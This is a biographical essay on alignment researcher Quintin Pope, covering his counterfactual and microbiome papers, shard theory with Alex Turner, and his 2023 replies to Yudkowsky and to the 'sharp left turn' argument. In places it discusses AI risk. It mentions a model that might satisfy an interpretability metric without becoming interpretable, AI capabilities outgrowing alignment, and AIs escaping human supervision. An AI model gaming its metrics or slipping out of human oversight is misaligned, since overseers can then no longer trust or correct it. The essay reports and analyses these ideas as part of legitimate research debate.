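# Quintin Pope: doctoral research at Oregon State and path into AI alignment writing

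## From physics to machine learning research at Oregon State

Quintin Pope is a machine learning researcher who began a doctorate in computer science at Oregon State University in 2019. While working on it, he became well known for writing about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend and value. With Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, he developed shard theory, an account of human values as many context-dependent influences on decisions, formed by past rewards. He has also persistently criticized the view that advanced AI will probably destroy humanity. One of his essays against this view won one of two $50,000 first prizes in a 2023 contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Another, a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, has drawn 233 comments,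 according to Pope's list of posts.

Most of this writing appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much early alignment theory was first posted. LessWrong is older and broader. Its activity had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015 but recovered after a relaunch in late 2017, according to a history on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The Alignment Forum takes only alignment research and opened under its present name in October 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. The same team maintains both sites on a shared database, as the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* explains, but keeps the Alignment Forum's membership small. Posts on either site get votes and comments instead of formal peer review, so Pope's essays and academic papers went through different kinds of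 scrutiny.

In self-supervised pre-training, a model learns to predict hidden or altered parts of unlabelled data. For example, the model guesses a hidden word in a sentence, training adjusts the model, and the process repeats over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually labelled, for one particular task. In reinforcement learning, a reward signal strengthens the computations that led to the reward. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the everyday example of a person seeing a friend smile. The brain's reward centre activates, and the thoughts that led to this, such as deciding to tell a joke, gain weight in later decisions.

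In a June 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope said that most of the cognition in both language models and human brains comes from self-supervised prediction, and that a small amount of reinforcement learning steers it. Shard theory relies heavily on this comparison.

### The route to Corvallis

Oregon State University's profile *The conscience of AI*, published on 14 February 2024, gives the fullest account of Pope's early path. Pope first wanted to be an astrophysicist and studied physics and applied mathematics at the University of Rochester. By the time he graduated in 2019, his interest had moved to artificial intelligence, which he expected would soon be a substantial force in the world. He told the university that he had worried "the default path we were going down would end up quite poorly for us." Within the field, alignment attracted him most. He chose Oregon State for its AI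 research and consistent funding, enrolled that autumn, and began working with Xiaoli Fern, a computer scientist there.

By this account, Pope's interest in alignment began about two years before the forum posts of December 2021. Pope gave the account more than four years after the event, when already a public voice on the subject. It is therefore weaker evidence than a record from the time, though it fits the dates.

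Xiaoli Fern works in applied machine learning, and her team has used recordings of birdsong to help biologists track birds. Her Oregon State University faculty page lists explainability and machine learning for the microbiome among her research interests. Pope's academic papers with her are on those two topics, and neither is an alignment paper in the sense LessWrong readers would use the word.

### Text counterfactuals

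A text classifier returns a label without a reason, which makes its mistakes hard to debug. One way to find the reason is to search for a counterfactual, a minimal edit to the input that changes the label. In *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, Pope and Fern (2021) described CLOSS, an automatic method for finding such edits. They published the paper at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing, whose proceedings list the authors as Fern and Pope (2021).

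Counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, which are edits that fool a classifier. An adversarial edit must also leave a human reader's judgment unchanged, but a counterfactual may change it, for example by turning a positive review into a negative one.

With images, researchers can find such edits by nudging pixel values a little at a time in whatever direction moves the classifier. Words do not allow this, since nothing lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". CLOSS gets round the problem by working on the embedding, the list of numbers into which a model converts each token (a word or piece of a word) before processing it. Call the original embedding E, the altered one E′, the classifier M and the desired label y′. CLOSS looks for the E′ that minimises

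cross-entropy(M(E′), y′) + Σ |e′ⱼ − eⱼ|

The cross-entropy term shrinks as the classifier's prediction moves towards the desired label. The sum is the total distance the token embeddings have moved, and penalising it keeps most of them where they were.

The result is a set of numbers that doesn't correspond to any actual sentence, so a language model has to turn it back into words. At each of the optimisation's 30 steps, the language model produces, for every position, the most likely token that it has not already produced there, which gives 30 candidate substitutions per position. Pope and Fern had to retrain the language model's output layer for this, because fine-tuning the classifier had changed its internal representations and the original output layer no longer matched them.

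Some substitutions work only when combined with others, so testing them one at a time would miss good combinations. To find these, Pope and Fern borrowed the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, which measures how much a player adds to a coalition. The players are substitutions, and a coalition's worth is how far it moves the classifier's score towards the other label. CLOSS estimates a substitution's value as the average worth of sampled coalitions that contain it, minus the average worth of those that do not. For example, if coalitions that include "worst" move a review's score by 0.6 on average and those without it move the score by 0.1, "worst" has a value of 0.5. To save time, CLOSS considers only the positions to which the classifier is most sensitive and samples coalitions of one fixed size. With the default settings, this takes about 300 evaluations, regardless of the text's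 length.

A beam search builds the final edit. It starts from the unedited text, adds one high-value substitution at a time, and keeps the 15 best partial edits after each round, ranked by the score for the desired label minus the fraction of tokens changed. It stops as soon as the label flips.

The paper's appendix includes a review of an episode of the detective series *Columbo* that praises the ingenious plot and supporting cast and ranks the episode among the best ever. CLOSS changed "best" to "worst", and the BERT classifier switched from positive to negative, although the rest of the praise was unchanged. In another review, "Excellent documentary" became "Very pathetic", and each change seemed to depend on the other for its effect. Pope and Fern concluded that a few sentiment words may trigger the classifier while it ignores most of the text. They found a comparable shortcut on a second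 task, judging whether a passage answers a question. Changing "last" to "new" in a question about Martin Luther's last sermon flipped the classification because the word no longer matched one in the passage.

They found no open-source counterfactual methods to compare against, so they ran existing methods for generating adversarial examples and removed the constraints that keep such edits hidden from human readers. Every method could change at most 15% of tokens. The table gives the percentage of texts on which each method failed to flip the label, followed in brackets by perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the edited text is, computed with the language model GPT-2 (lower is better). HotFlip uses the classifier's gradients to pick word swaps, while BERT-Attack takes its replacements from a language model and does not use the classifier's internals. RoBERTa and BERT are the two classifiers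 tested.

| Method | Short film reviews, RoBERTa | Short film reviews, BERT | Question answering, RoBERTa | Question answering, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2 (72.4) | 4.1 (98.9) | 5.1 (92.4) | 3.5 (143) |
| HotFlip, optimised | 7.1 (122) | 4.5 (129) | 3.4 (125) | 2.1 (178) |
| BERT-Attack, unconstrained | 6.3 (78.2) | 22.2 (120) | 6.7 (87.1) | 4.9 (156) |

CLOSS had the lowest failure rate on film reviews, while HotFlip, once Pope and Fern had tuned it, was better at flipping labels on question answering. CLOSS had a clearer advantage over HotFlip in text quality. Eight human evaluators ranked edits of 100 short reviews for grammar and gave CLOSS an average rank of 1.54, against 1.68 for BERT-Attack and 2.50 for HotFlip. Pope and Fern report statistical significance only for the gap with HotFlip, and the sample included only reviews on which all three methods had succeeded.

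Removing Shapley values from CLOSS raised its failure rate on film reviews with RoBERTa from 4.2% to 9.4%, and in a test with BERT a wider beam search did not make up for the loss. Removing the optimisation of embeddings raised the rate to 7.3%, though the text read more naturally. CLOSS needs more computation than the tuned HotFlip. It queried RoBERTa an average of 558 times per film review, against 305 for HotFlip, and on question answering the averages were 455 and 90. CLOSS also needs full access to the classifier's internals, works only on classifiers built from pre-trained language models, and can replace words but not insert or delete them.

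According to the university's profile, this research left Pope less apprehensive about AI. The reason is unclear. The closest he comes to explaining it is his remark in the same article that many arguments from before there was "any AI worthy of the name" had turned out wrong. Perhaps close work on a real model made the older, more abstract arguments seem remote. But the results could just as well have made someone more apprehensive, since the classifier was right on 97% of short reviews yet reversed its judgment over one adjective.

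### A language model for gut bacteria

Pope's other project with Fern applied language-processing techniques to biology. It was under way by mid-2023, when AXRP host Daniel Filan introduced him as a student using such techniques on taxonomic and metagenomic data. The full paper appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology* in May 2025. Pope's bibliography on csauthors.net has one entry, a 2024 conference paper on how neural networks learn.

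*Learning a deep language model for microbiomes* (Pope, Varma and colleagues, 2025) starts from an analogy between gut bacteria and words. A bacterium's role can change with the other microbes present, just as the meaning of "fly" changes between "I caught a fly" and "I like to fly". Earlier work by two of the co-authors, Christine Tataru and Maude David, had given each type of bacterium a fixed list of numbers based on which others it tends to occur with. The new model was meant to produce a representation that depends on the whole community.

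The researchers made each gut sample look like a text by ranking its bacteria from most to least abundant and keeping at most the top 512. They then fed the ordered list into a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Their transformer was small, with about 7 million parameters.

Pre-training used 18,480 samples from the American Gut Project, a crowdsourced collection, and a method called ELECTRA. One network, the generator, receives a sample with 15% of its bacteria hidden and learns to fill them in. A second network, the discriminator, receives the completed sample and learns to identify which entries the generator supplied. The researchers made the task harder by switching to a better-trained generator every 15 passes through the data. They then discarded the generator and kept the discriminator as a general-purpose model of gut samples. Pre-training took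 about 23 hours on a single graphics processor, at an estimated cost of $9.44.

For each prediction task, the team froze the main body of the network and trained only the input layer and a small classifier on top. The most important task was to distinguish people with inflammatory bowel disease from people without it. The training data for that task also came from the American Gut Project, but the team tested the resulting model on two independent studies, HMP2 (197 samples) and Halfvarson (564 samples), without further training on either. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a random patient above a random healthy person. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

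| Method | American Gut | HMP2 | Halfvarson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.687 | 0.682 | 0.805 |
| Average of the earlier fixed representations | 0.646 | 0.668 | 0.752 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.571 | 0.570 | 0.578 |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.607 | 0.706 | 0.488 |
| Random forest on raw abundances | 0.717 | 0.657 | 0.530 |

A random forest, a much older technique that combines many decision trees, had the highest score within the American Gut data, and it also beat the transformer at predicting how often people ate fruit and vegetables. Pope and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to capture patterns that carry over to new data. On Halfvarson, which shares only 34% of its bacterial variants with the American Gut collection, the random forest's performance fell almost to chance, while the transformer's did not. On HMP2, where the overlap is 51%, the methods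 performed much more similarly.

The transfer result is good, with two qualifications. First, the test was not entirely blind, because the researchers appear to have changed their training procedure after seeing it fail on the same two independent datasets. They originally decided how long to train the classifier by checking it against held-out American Gut samples, and the transformer scored 0.719 on Halfvarson and 0.460 on HMP2, the latter worse than guessing. The scores in the table for the independent studies come from the replacement, an ensemble of ten classifiers, each trained for a single pass. Second, averaging the older fixed representations, with the same kind of ensemble on top, already reached 0.752 on Halfvarson. That score is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the older approach's best result on the test data, but it suggests that the transformer itself accounts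 for only part of the improvement over the random forest.

The biological findings are also mixed. Bacteria from the same phylum, a broad taxonomic group, clustered together more cleanly in the new representations, by about 20 percentage points. The team then listed the bacteria that most influenced the model's predictions and checked the 13 they could identify to genus level against a public database. Five matched known associations with health or disease, two were new, and six belonged to genera with mixed associations. For example, *Lactobacillus* counted towards health in the model, but eight of its nine markers in the database are more common in patients.

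*A Transformer Foundation Model for Microbiome Science* (Pope, Varma and colleagues, 2026) condensed the work into four pages for the AI for Accelerated Research Symposium. Pope and colleagues compare the 0.805 on Halfvarson with 0.578 for the best "equivalently trained" baseline, principal component analysis. They leave out the 0.752, presumably because of how they had selected it. The field has meanwhile moved to larger collections. The preprint *Learning the Language of the Microbiome with Transformers* describes models pre-trained on more than 539,000 microbiome datapoints, about 29 times as many as Pope's team used, and reports consistent gains from pre-training.

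In the symposium paper's acknowledgements, which link this biology to Pope's other interest, the team thanks the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy's Long-Term Future Scholarship Program. Open Philanthropy has described such early-career funding as support for work and study related to improving the long-term future. The acknowledgements do not name the scholarship holder, but Pope is the most likely of the five co-authors.

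## First alignment posts and shard theory with Alex Turner, 2021–2022

Pope was posting on LessWrong by 13 October 2021 and may have commented there earlier. His post of that date, a short proposal for locating useful subnetworks inside large models, had 9 points and no comments on GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative interface to the site. On 23 November he posted a link to a DeepMind paper on how the game-playing program AlphaZero acquires human chess concepts. GreaterWrong lists that post at 8 points. Both posts concerned what goes on inside a trained network, as did his more substantial posts that winter.

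On 3 December Pope wrote about *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), a new paper from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers had used a prompt to steer language models towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, and larger models benefited more. On programming tests, the prompt hurt small models but slightly helped large ones. Pope took the results as evidence that stronger AIs have better internal models of human values, and that a few well-chosen training updates can connect those models to what the AI does. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected that even Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, would have predicted the same results. Pope accepted that they need not change Yudkowsky's mind. He attributed the disagreement to his own optimism about interpretability, the study of how networks arrive at their outputs, which he thought might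 let researchers extract a "human values module" from a trained model.

### Lessons from brain research

Pope defended this optimism two weeks later in *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021). The essay opens with a thought experiment in which an alien hands over a collection of AIs, some about as smart as a rat and some as smart as a person. Each is unique, and nobody has its training data. The AIs run constantly, so researchers cannot copy or pause them. To see inside, researchers must open the hardware, where they can insert at most ten electrodes, each much larger than the circuits it touches. They have only 1960s technology.

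The alien AIs stand for brains, and neuroscientists working under these constraints found the reward system, even though progress in machine learning would suggest that they'd learn very little. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that electrical current in certain regions of a rat's brain was rewarding, and in 1963 Robert Heath showed something similar in humans.

Pope thought that publication bias and the greater effort spent on neuroscience explained part of the gap. He also suspected that larger networks are easier to interpret, and that common training methods make artificial networks needlessly hard to understand. Dropout, for example, randomly switches off a share of the neurons at each step of training. At 10%, a network that stored the concept "tree" in a single neuron would lose it a tenth of the time. To keep the concept 99.9% of the time, the network must spread it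 over at least three neurons, since the chance of losing all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. Brains also have much sparser connections, which may push them towards more compact representations. Brains did not evolve to be easy to study, so Pope concluded that engineers who tried to make networks interpretable should be able to do better.

He also proposed a way to measure progress. Earlier researchers had identified neurons in a language model that carry particular facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, and had weakened the model's recall of a fact by suppressing those neurons. Pope suggested averaging this effect over many facts, then retraining the model with different designs to see which made its knowledge easier to suppress. Developers could even train a model directly for a high score, but he warned that it might then learn to satisfy the metric without becoming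 more interpretable. He wanted independent metrics as a check.

One commenter replied that the brain's reward centres only roughly match the human idea of reward, and that ignoring the difference would be disastrous for anyone relying on such readings to align a superhuman AI. Another argued that brains must survive blows and parasites, which favours redundancy, whereas optimisation compresses artificial networks tightly. Pope answered that dropout disturbs artificial networks far more often than blows disturb brains, and that several easily activated reward centres are a terrible defence against parasites. He claimed that brains show how much more interpretable a capable system can be, but he did not expect neuroscience methods to transfer directly to AI.

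The reward example has a further weakness under shard theory. Pope and Turner later argued that values are learned, even though genes build the reward circuits. Finding a region that sits in much the same place in every brain is therefore a poor guide to finding what a particular brain has come to care about. The essay's brief mention of researchers who reversibly switched off a learned fear in mice is better evidence. Still, one reader who spent several months that winter evaluating alignment research said the comparison did more than almost anything else to convince them of interpretability's potential.

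### Why networks stop memorising

In *Hypothesis: gradient descent prefers general circuits* (2022), Pope moved from interpreting trained networks to explaining how training shapes them. He wrote about grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Researchers had trained small networks on some of the possible problems in modular arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers and taking the remainder after division by a fixed number. The networks soon answered these problems almost perfectly but failed on the rest, which they began to solve only after much more training. It was unclear why further training changed the networks when they were already making almost no errors on the training problems.

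Pope's explanation rests on how often training reinforces each part of a network. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a network a little at a time in response to its errors on a few examples. A network that has memorised two answers could store each in its own small circuit (a group of connected neurons that carries out one computation) or both in a shared circuit. Only one example reinforces each separate circuit, and training on everything else tends to erode it. The shared circuit is reinforced by both examples, so it recovers twice as often and eventually takes over. Pope used "general" to mean only that a circuit produces correct answers for more of the training data. The shared circuit in this example still memorises, and would fail on new problems.

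In the more speculative part of the essay, Pope suggested how many such mergers could produce a general rule. The network would first merge its memorised answers into partial rules, each valid over some range, and later combine these into one rule for all cases. If p = 97, for example, one partial rule could be ordinary multiplication, which works for 5 × 7 because 35 is below 97. Another could be to multiply and then subtract 97, which works for 10 × 12 because 120 − 97 gives the correct answer, 23. Partial rules would already solve some unseen problems, so accuracy would rise gradually.

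Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had proposed a different explanation, in which the network settles on a complicated memorising solution, drifts more or less at random, and then quickly becomes confident once it finds the simpler general one. Pope pointed out that in the published graph the improvement on unseen problems lasted about 770,000 steps, around three quarters of the training run, and looked sudden only because the graph used a logarithmic scale. Shah replied that a slow change was to be expected, because a network that makes few errors receives only tiny updates. He agreed that shallow circuits probably do combine in most networks, but thought grokking was strange enough to need its own explanation.

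Shah suggested a test. If tiny updates were the bottleneck, raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, should speed up grokking once it had started. Tom Lieberum, another commenter, tried this and at first found a large speed-up. Pope then did his own runs, raising the rate after 1,000 steps. At 50 times the original rate the network generalised sooner, but at 10 times it never fully generalised. Shah took this as evidence against his explanation. Pope thought the result was stranger than either explanation predicted, and further runs by Lieberum on other tasks were also inconsistent. The experiments counted against one of Shah's predictions but did not confirm Pope's mechanism. Two weeks later, in reply to Hebbar (2022), *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?*, Pope recommended the essay as a favourite but said he was not certain it was correct.

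Much alignment theory of the period was about an idealised agent pursuing a single goal. Pope instead asked which computations training would strengthen, and suggested measurements that could prove him wrong. He wrote with much more confidence than the evidence supported, as no one had tested the main claims of either essay when he published them.

### The collaboration with Turner

Turner says he and Pope began working together in early 2022, when they "noticed glaring problems at the heart of 'classical' alignment arguments" and derived shard theory by rethinking them. Those arguments were about what an AI's goal would be, and Turner and Pope questioned the assumption that it would have one fixed goal.

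This was a change of direction for Turner. Much of his earlier work showed mathematically when agents with various goals would tend to seek power. In that work he often treated a reward function as specifying the agent's goal, which he now calls wrong. In his revised view, reward adjusts how strongly each experience changes the network, and so shapes the circuits that form, but the AI need not end up wanting reward. This is close to Pope's reasoning about grokking, though Turner does not say in his account which of them contributed which idea.

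*Shard Theory* (2022) collects twelve posts under the names of Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith, though neither Foster nor Smith has a byline on an individual post. Turner wrote or co-wrote eleven. Pope co-wrote the opening post and the main statement of the theory, and he alone wrote one on why evolution is a bad analogy for AI training, an argument he returned to in 2023. The bylines are weak evidence about who had the ideas.

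The opening post, *Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment*, appeared on 14 July 2022. Humans are the only generally intelligent agents anyone can observe acquiring values, and Pope and Turner wanted alignment researchers to study that process. One reason, Pope told AXRP in 2023, was that anyone trying to align AI with human values should know what those values are and how they arise. His more ambitious reason was that the best way to align an AI would be to have it form values by a process as close as possible to the human one.

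Pope compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it leaves out the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint. Someone who doesn't know which features matter should therefore repeat the process that made the original. The host, Daniel Filan, answered that a camera gives much finer control over the features people can measure. Pope conceded that the analogy failed there, because he saw no working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera. The analogy also hides a problem with the ambitious reason, which is that the human process produces cruel people as well as kind ones, so copying it faithfully would not be enough.

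### How a shard forms

Shard theory assumes that most of the cortex starts with little built-in knowledge of how to behave. In the theory, the cortex then learns mainly by prediction, as language models do in Pope's comparison, and hardwired reward circuits steer that learning. Pope qualified the first assumption in his AXRP interview, saying that genes do set the cortex's initial structure and specify some behaviour directly, but that this structure carries little information about behaviour.

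The main essay, *The shard theory of human values* (September 2022), follows a baby learning to like juice. Drinking juice sets off a reward circuit, which strengthens the computations that led to the drink. The baby acquires a simple reflex to grab and drink juice when it is in front of them, but does not yet make plans to get juice or have a general desire for it.

Meanwhile, the baby's predictive learning is building a rough model of the room. Suppose the model includes juice that is within reach but behind the baby. The baby happens to turn round, sees the juice, and grabs it by the old reflex. The reward now strengthens turning round as well as grabbing, specifically when the baby believes there is juice behind it. After many such episodes, the baby's behaviour depends on where it thinks the juice is, even when the juice is out of sight.

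A crude form of planning can develop in the same way. If the baby's model predicts that a movement will bring juice into view, a circuit that triggers the movement because of that prediction will tend to earn reward and grow stronger. Pope and Turner call the resulting bundle of influences a juice shard. Other rewards build other shards. In CHAI's example of the smiling friend, a "friendship-shard" becomes active when the friend is nearby.

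Shards can favour different actions. A baby that turns towards the juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice gets neither, so learning tends to eliminate this dithering. Pope and Turner describe the outcome as bidding. The juice shard makes the planner more likely to choose plans that the baby's model predicts will lead to juice, and may make it less likely to choose others. The planner has to settle on one course of action. "Bidding" is a metaphor, since Pope and Turner thought most shards optimise only in the sense that a thermostat or a bacterium does.

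Turner also used the theory to explain some familiar biases. People tend to care more about someone they can see than about someone far away. On Turner's account, the circuits for caring about a friend formed mostly in that friend's presence, so they activate most readily when the friend is there. Turner was hopeful about what the theory implied for AI. If an AI's decisions come from many shards, people do not have to specify one perfect goal, and the more they strengthen the shards that favour human welfare, the more weight that welfare gets.

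David Udell, a participant in the SERI MATS mentoring programme, wrote a more general account, *Shard Theory: An Overview*. It describes a research programme on how the pattern of rewards an agent receives relates to the values it learns, in both AI systems and people.

### Objections and later standing

Some readers disputed the theory's starting assumptions. One LessWrong commenter cited twin studies and genetic predictors as evidence that genes account for part of the variation in human biases. This is strong evidence against a version of the theory in which genes do nothing after building a blank cortex. It is weaker evidence against the version Pope defended, because inherited differences in reward circuits or learning speed would also make biases heritable. But a person's history of rewards would explain less of their character if these inherited differences explained more.

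Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis." Ngo thought it mostly restated what many machine learning researchers already assumed, that neural networks are collections of heuristics. Ngo also thought it neglected the most interesting question of how simple heuristics might combine into an agent that pursues goals coherently. For example, ordinary concern for other people can develop into a strict utilitarianism that governs everything a person does. If an AI's shards merged in a similar way, the result could look much like the single-minded optimiser that shard theory was meant to replace.

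Another commenter liked the theory better but raised the same objection, that it explains little about how simple rules for getting juice become shards that negotiate like small rational agents.

Turner replied that he meant interlocking heuristics from which intelligence is gradually built, not just a heap of shallow statistical rules. He had also discussed how shards might settle into stable goals in a post about training an AI to value diamonds. But he agreed that the gap was substantial, and said he had burned out before getting past introductory material. He felt that some critics who told him everyone already knew the theory did not seem to understand it themselves.

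Pope acknowledged in 2023 that the theory's successes were mostly retrodictions, meaning explanations of things people already knew, such as the bias towards people one can see. A theory that can posit a new shard for each observed preference can explain a great deal after the fact, so Ngo's complaint is a serious objection to the 2022 essays. However, the essays do make a claim about mechanism, which researchers can check by looking inside trained networks.

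Turner tried to do this with Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, whom he mentored at MATS. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to solve mazes, and found they could steer it by altering its internal activity. Adding one set of numbers to that activity, for instance, made the network head for the top right of the maze. Turner regards this work as strong evidence that networks learn a blend of goals that switch on in different situations. It is better evidence than another explanation of a known bias would be. But a maze-solver is far simpler than a person, and the finding does not show how shards would combine in a system that can reflect on its own values.

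The experience lowered Turner's opinion of this kind of work. He later wrote that he saw little value in further theoretical research, even in shard theory, which he still considered better than most alignment theory. He preferred to read papers and run experiments at Google DeepMind. When LessWrong users reviewed the posts from 2022, he learned that more of them had appreciated the shard theory essays than he had realised.

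### The paper roundups

Pope was also reading widely in the experimental literature, and in the autumn of 2022 he began to share the results. Pope's list of posts shows four roundups of research papers between 10 September and 10 October. The third dealt with using interpretability to guide training, and the fourth with inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learning system favour some solutions over others. The series then lapsed until July 2023, when Pope restarted it with support from Cavendish Labs and a Lightspeed grant. The new instalment returned to the puzzle from his February 2022 essay, under the title *Grokking is maybe not that big a deal?*

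## Criticism of doom arguments, a prize and mentoring, 2023

In early 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope thought optimists too often met such claims with general doubts and left the specific arguments unanswered. On 21 March he published *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a segment-by-segment reply to the podcast. He explained why he rejected Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking alignment impossible with current methods, but he did not offer a new one. He put the chance of doom at about 5%, without showing how he had reached the figure.

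### Mind space and ice cream

Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny region, so that an AI from elsewhere in the sphere would probably be nothing like a person. Pope called this picture extremely misleading, because real data with many dimensions almost never fill the space available to them. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels, for example, looks like static rather than a photograph. Pope expected the minds that engineers could soon build to occupy a similarly small part of the space of possible minds. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained an image classifier with nearly 30 million parameters by adjusting only 40 quantities.

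He also thought that language models learn in much the same way as brains because few learning processes work well. He inferred this from the fact that the engineers had not been trying to copy the brain. Near-future AIs would also learn mostly from human writing, which he expected to make them even more humanlike.

This is a good argument against treating an AI as a random draw from all possible minds, but it is weaker evidence about what the AI would want, since human minds are also alike in this sense and some are cruel. The experiment also dealt with image recognition, and Pope granted that ordinary training, which adjusts every parameter, is much less restrictive.

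Yudkowsky's other main example was evolution, which selected human ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who want ice cream. He concluded that training a system on an objective doesn't make the system pursue that objective. Pope replied that ancestors who ate sugar and fat had more children, so humans inherited reward circuits that respond to both. When a person today eats ice cream, those circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. This last step is ordinary reinforcement learning, as in shard theory's story of the baby and the juice. Pope's lesson for AI was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." He added that this is hard in practice because developers often use learned reward functions whose details they don't know.

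In a later edit he separated three levels of learning. Evolution changes the genome, which corresponds to an AI's training code. Experience changes the connections between neurons, which correspond to a network's weights, and moment-to-moment neural activity corresponds to its activations. On this view, each modern person is a fresh training run on new data, not a system trained in the Stone Age and then deployed in a city. Two systems trained on different data usually differ more than one system does when its surroundings change, so Pope thought the comparison with evolution made AI look less predictable than it is.

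Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison of alignment with computer security. In security, attackers adapt, so a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none. Pope saw no such opponent in training, so he considered a method that produced good values 99% of the time close to a full solution. That depends on how bad the other 1% is, and 99% is far too low if a single failure could be fatal, as Yudkowsky believes.

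Yudkowsky commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He was also surprised that anyone would answer an unscripted podcast for a lay audience instead of his essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Pope pointed out that he had answered an item from that list seven months earlier, in his shard theory post on evolution. That post had attracted less than 5% of the comments the new one got in a day.

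Pope offered his section on self-improvement as the strongest, though he most wanted a reply about evolution. Yudkowsky had said on the podcast that current AI does not get smarter as it runs, and Pope had countered that models improve throughout training. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him and that he had meant GPT-4 learns nothing while answering users. Pope accepted the correction but still thought the argument wrong. He wrote that developers could already make models learn continuously, but mostly chose not to because of the cost and the risk that users would feed them bad data. He therefore did not think one breakthrough would release a large amount of untapped ability. Yudkowsky did not address the evolution argument in that exchange.

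### Evolution and the sharp left turn

People also use evolution to argue that AI will improve very suddenly. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky, had described a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities suddenly generalise widely while its alignment does not. His main analogy was to humans, who reached the Moon without evolving to do so and also invented contraception. Pope responded on 11 April 2023 with *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

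Pope's first premise is about what animals lose when they die. An animal learns all its life, but only its genes reach the next generation, and everything it has learned disappears. Humans can pass on part of their knowledge through culture. The second premise is that brains learn far faster than genomes change. Pope assumed two brain updates a second and a generation of 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

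Evolution takes one step per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in the culture, knowledge accumulates about 100,000 times faster than it does through genes. Pope concluded that individual brains had improved smoothly, but what these powerful learners learned was lost every generation, and human capabilities shot up once culture prevented most of that loss.

The third premise is that AI developers don't waste effort on this scale. They put most of their computing power into one large training run, not into millions of small runs that they then delete. Pope doubted that OpenAI had used as much total computation to tune GPT-4's design as it used in the final run. Developers train each new model from scratch, but each model uses several times more computing power than the last, so reusing the old work would add comparatively little.

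Pope concluded that forecasters should not cite evolution at all, even as an illustration, because the cause of the human jump is known and AI development lacks it. He compared evolution to EVO-Inc., a fictional car company run by insane space clowns who fit landmines as hubcaps. Its cars sometimes explode, but other carmakers can learn nothing from that.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely read commentary on AI, called this "quite a leap" in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023). He objected that the same standard would rule out most other arguments from past cases, and that sceptics of AI risk do not apply it elsewhere. He added that if a company with landmines for hubcaps had come to dominate the car market, that would be worth knowing. A comment under the response, apparently by Pope, defended the example as showing two situations that look alike but have entirely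 different causes. Mowshowitz's argument is stronger. No one can be certain why a single event deep in the past happened, so evolution should still count as evidence, though Pope gives good reasons to give it little weight.

Pope did not rule out rapid progress. He considered two ways it could happen:

- AIs contribute to AI research, and progress speeds up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do.
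- AIs seek out new training data that give them useful abilities, for example by running fast cycles of biological experiments.

He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thought researchers could study early versions of each. He also expected alignment methods to survive the change. He listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and urged researchers to test the techniques against the advances. He foresaw no catastrophic clash between any technique and any advance, only problems that ordinary engineering could fix. The main exception was interpretability methods that depend on a network's internal structure, since a new design could make them useless. Pope said this made him more sceptical of such methods as an approach to alignment, a clear retreat from his "radical optimism" of December 2021.

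The most substantial reply came from Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes agreed with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thought Pope had explained only part of human progress, which in his view requires people to generate and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. Pope had discussed sharing at length but left out the selection and the open-ended building.

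Byrnes gave the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, even without new data, because they can tell which ideas make sense. He wrote that publicly available AI models could not yet accumulate knowledge this way, but he expected future ones to. Yudkowsky had made a similar point about systems that learn as they run. Byrnes also rejected the idea that the supply of new data would limit an AI's progress, since some scientists get far more out of each measurement than others.

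To show why this threatens alignment, Byrnes imagined a demigod called Ev, who designs humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives such as a taste for sugar, and leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. The story is also a good answer to Pope's advice not to reward bad actions, because humans invented ice cream themselves while Ev was not there to withhold the reward. Pope could reply that developers, unlike Ev, can watch and correct their systems. Byrnes accepted that supervision makes a big difference, but doubted that people would stay closely involved once AIs could make discoveries on their own.

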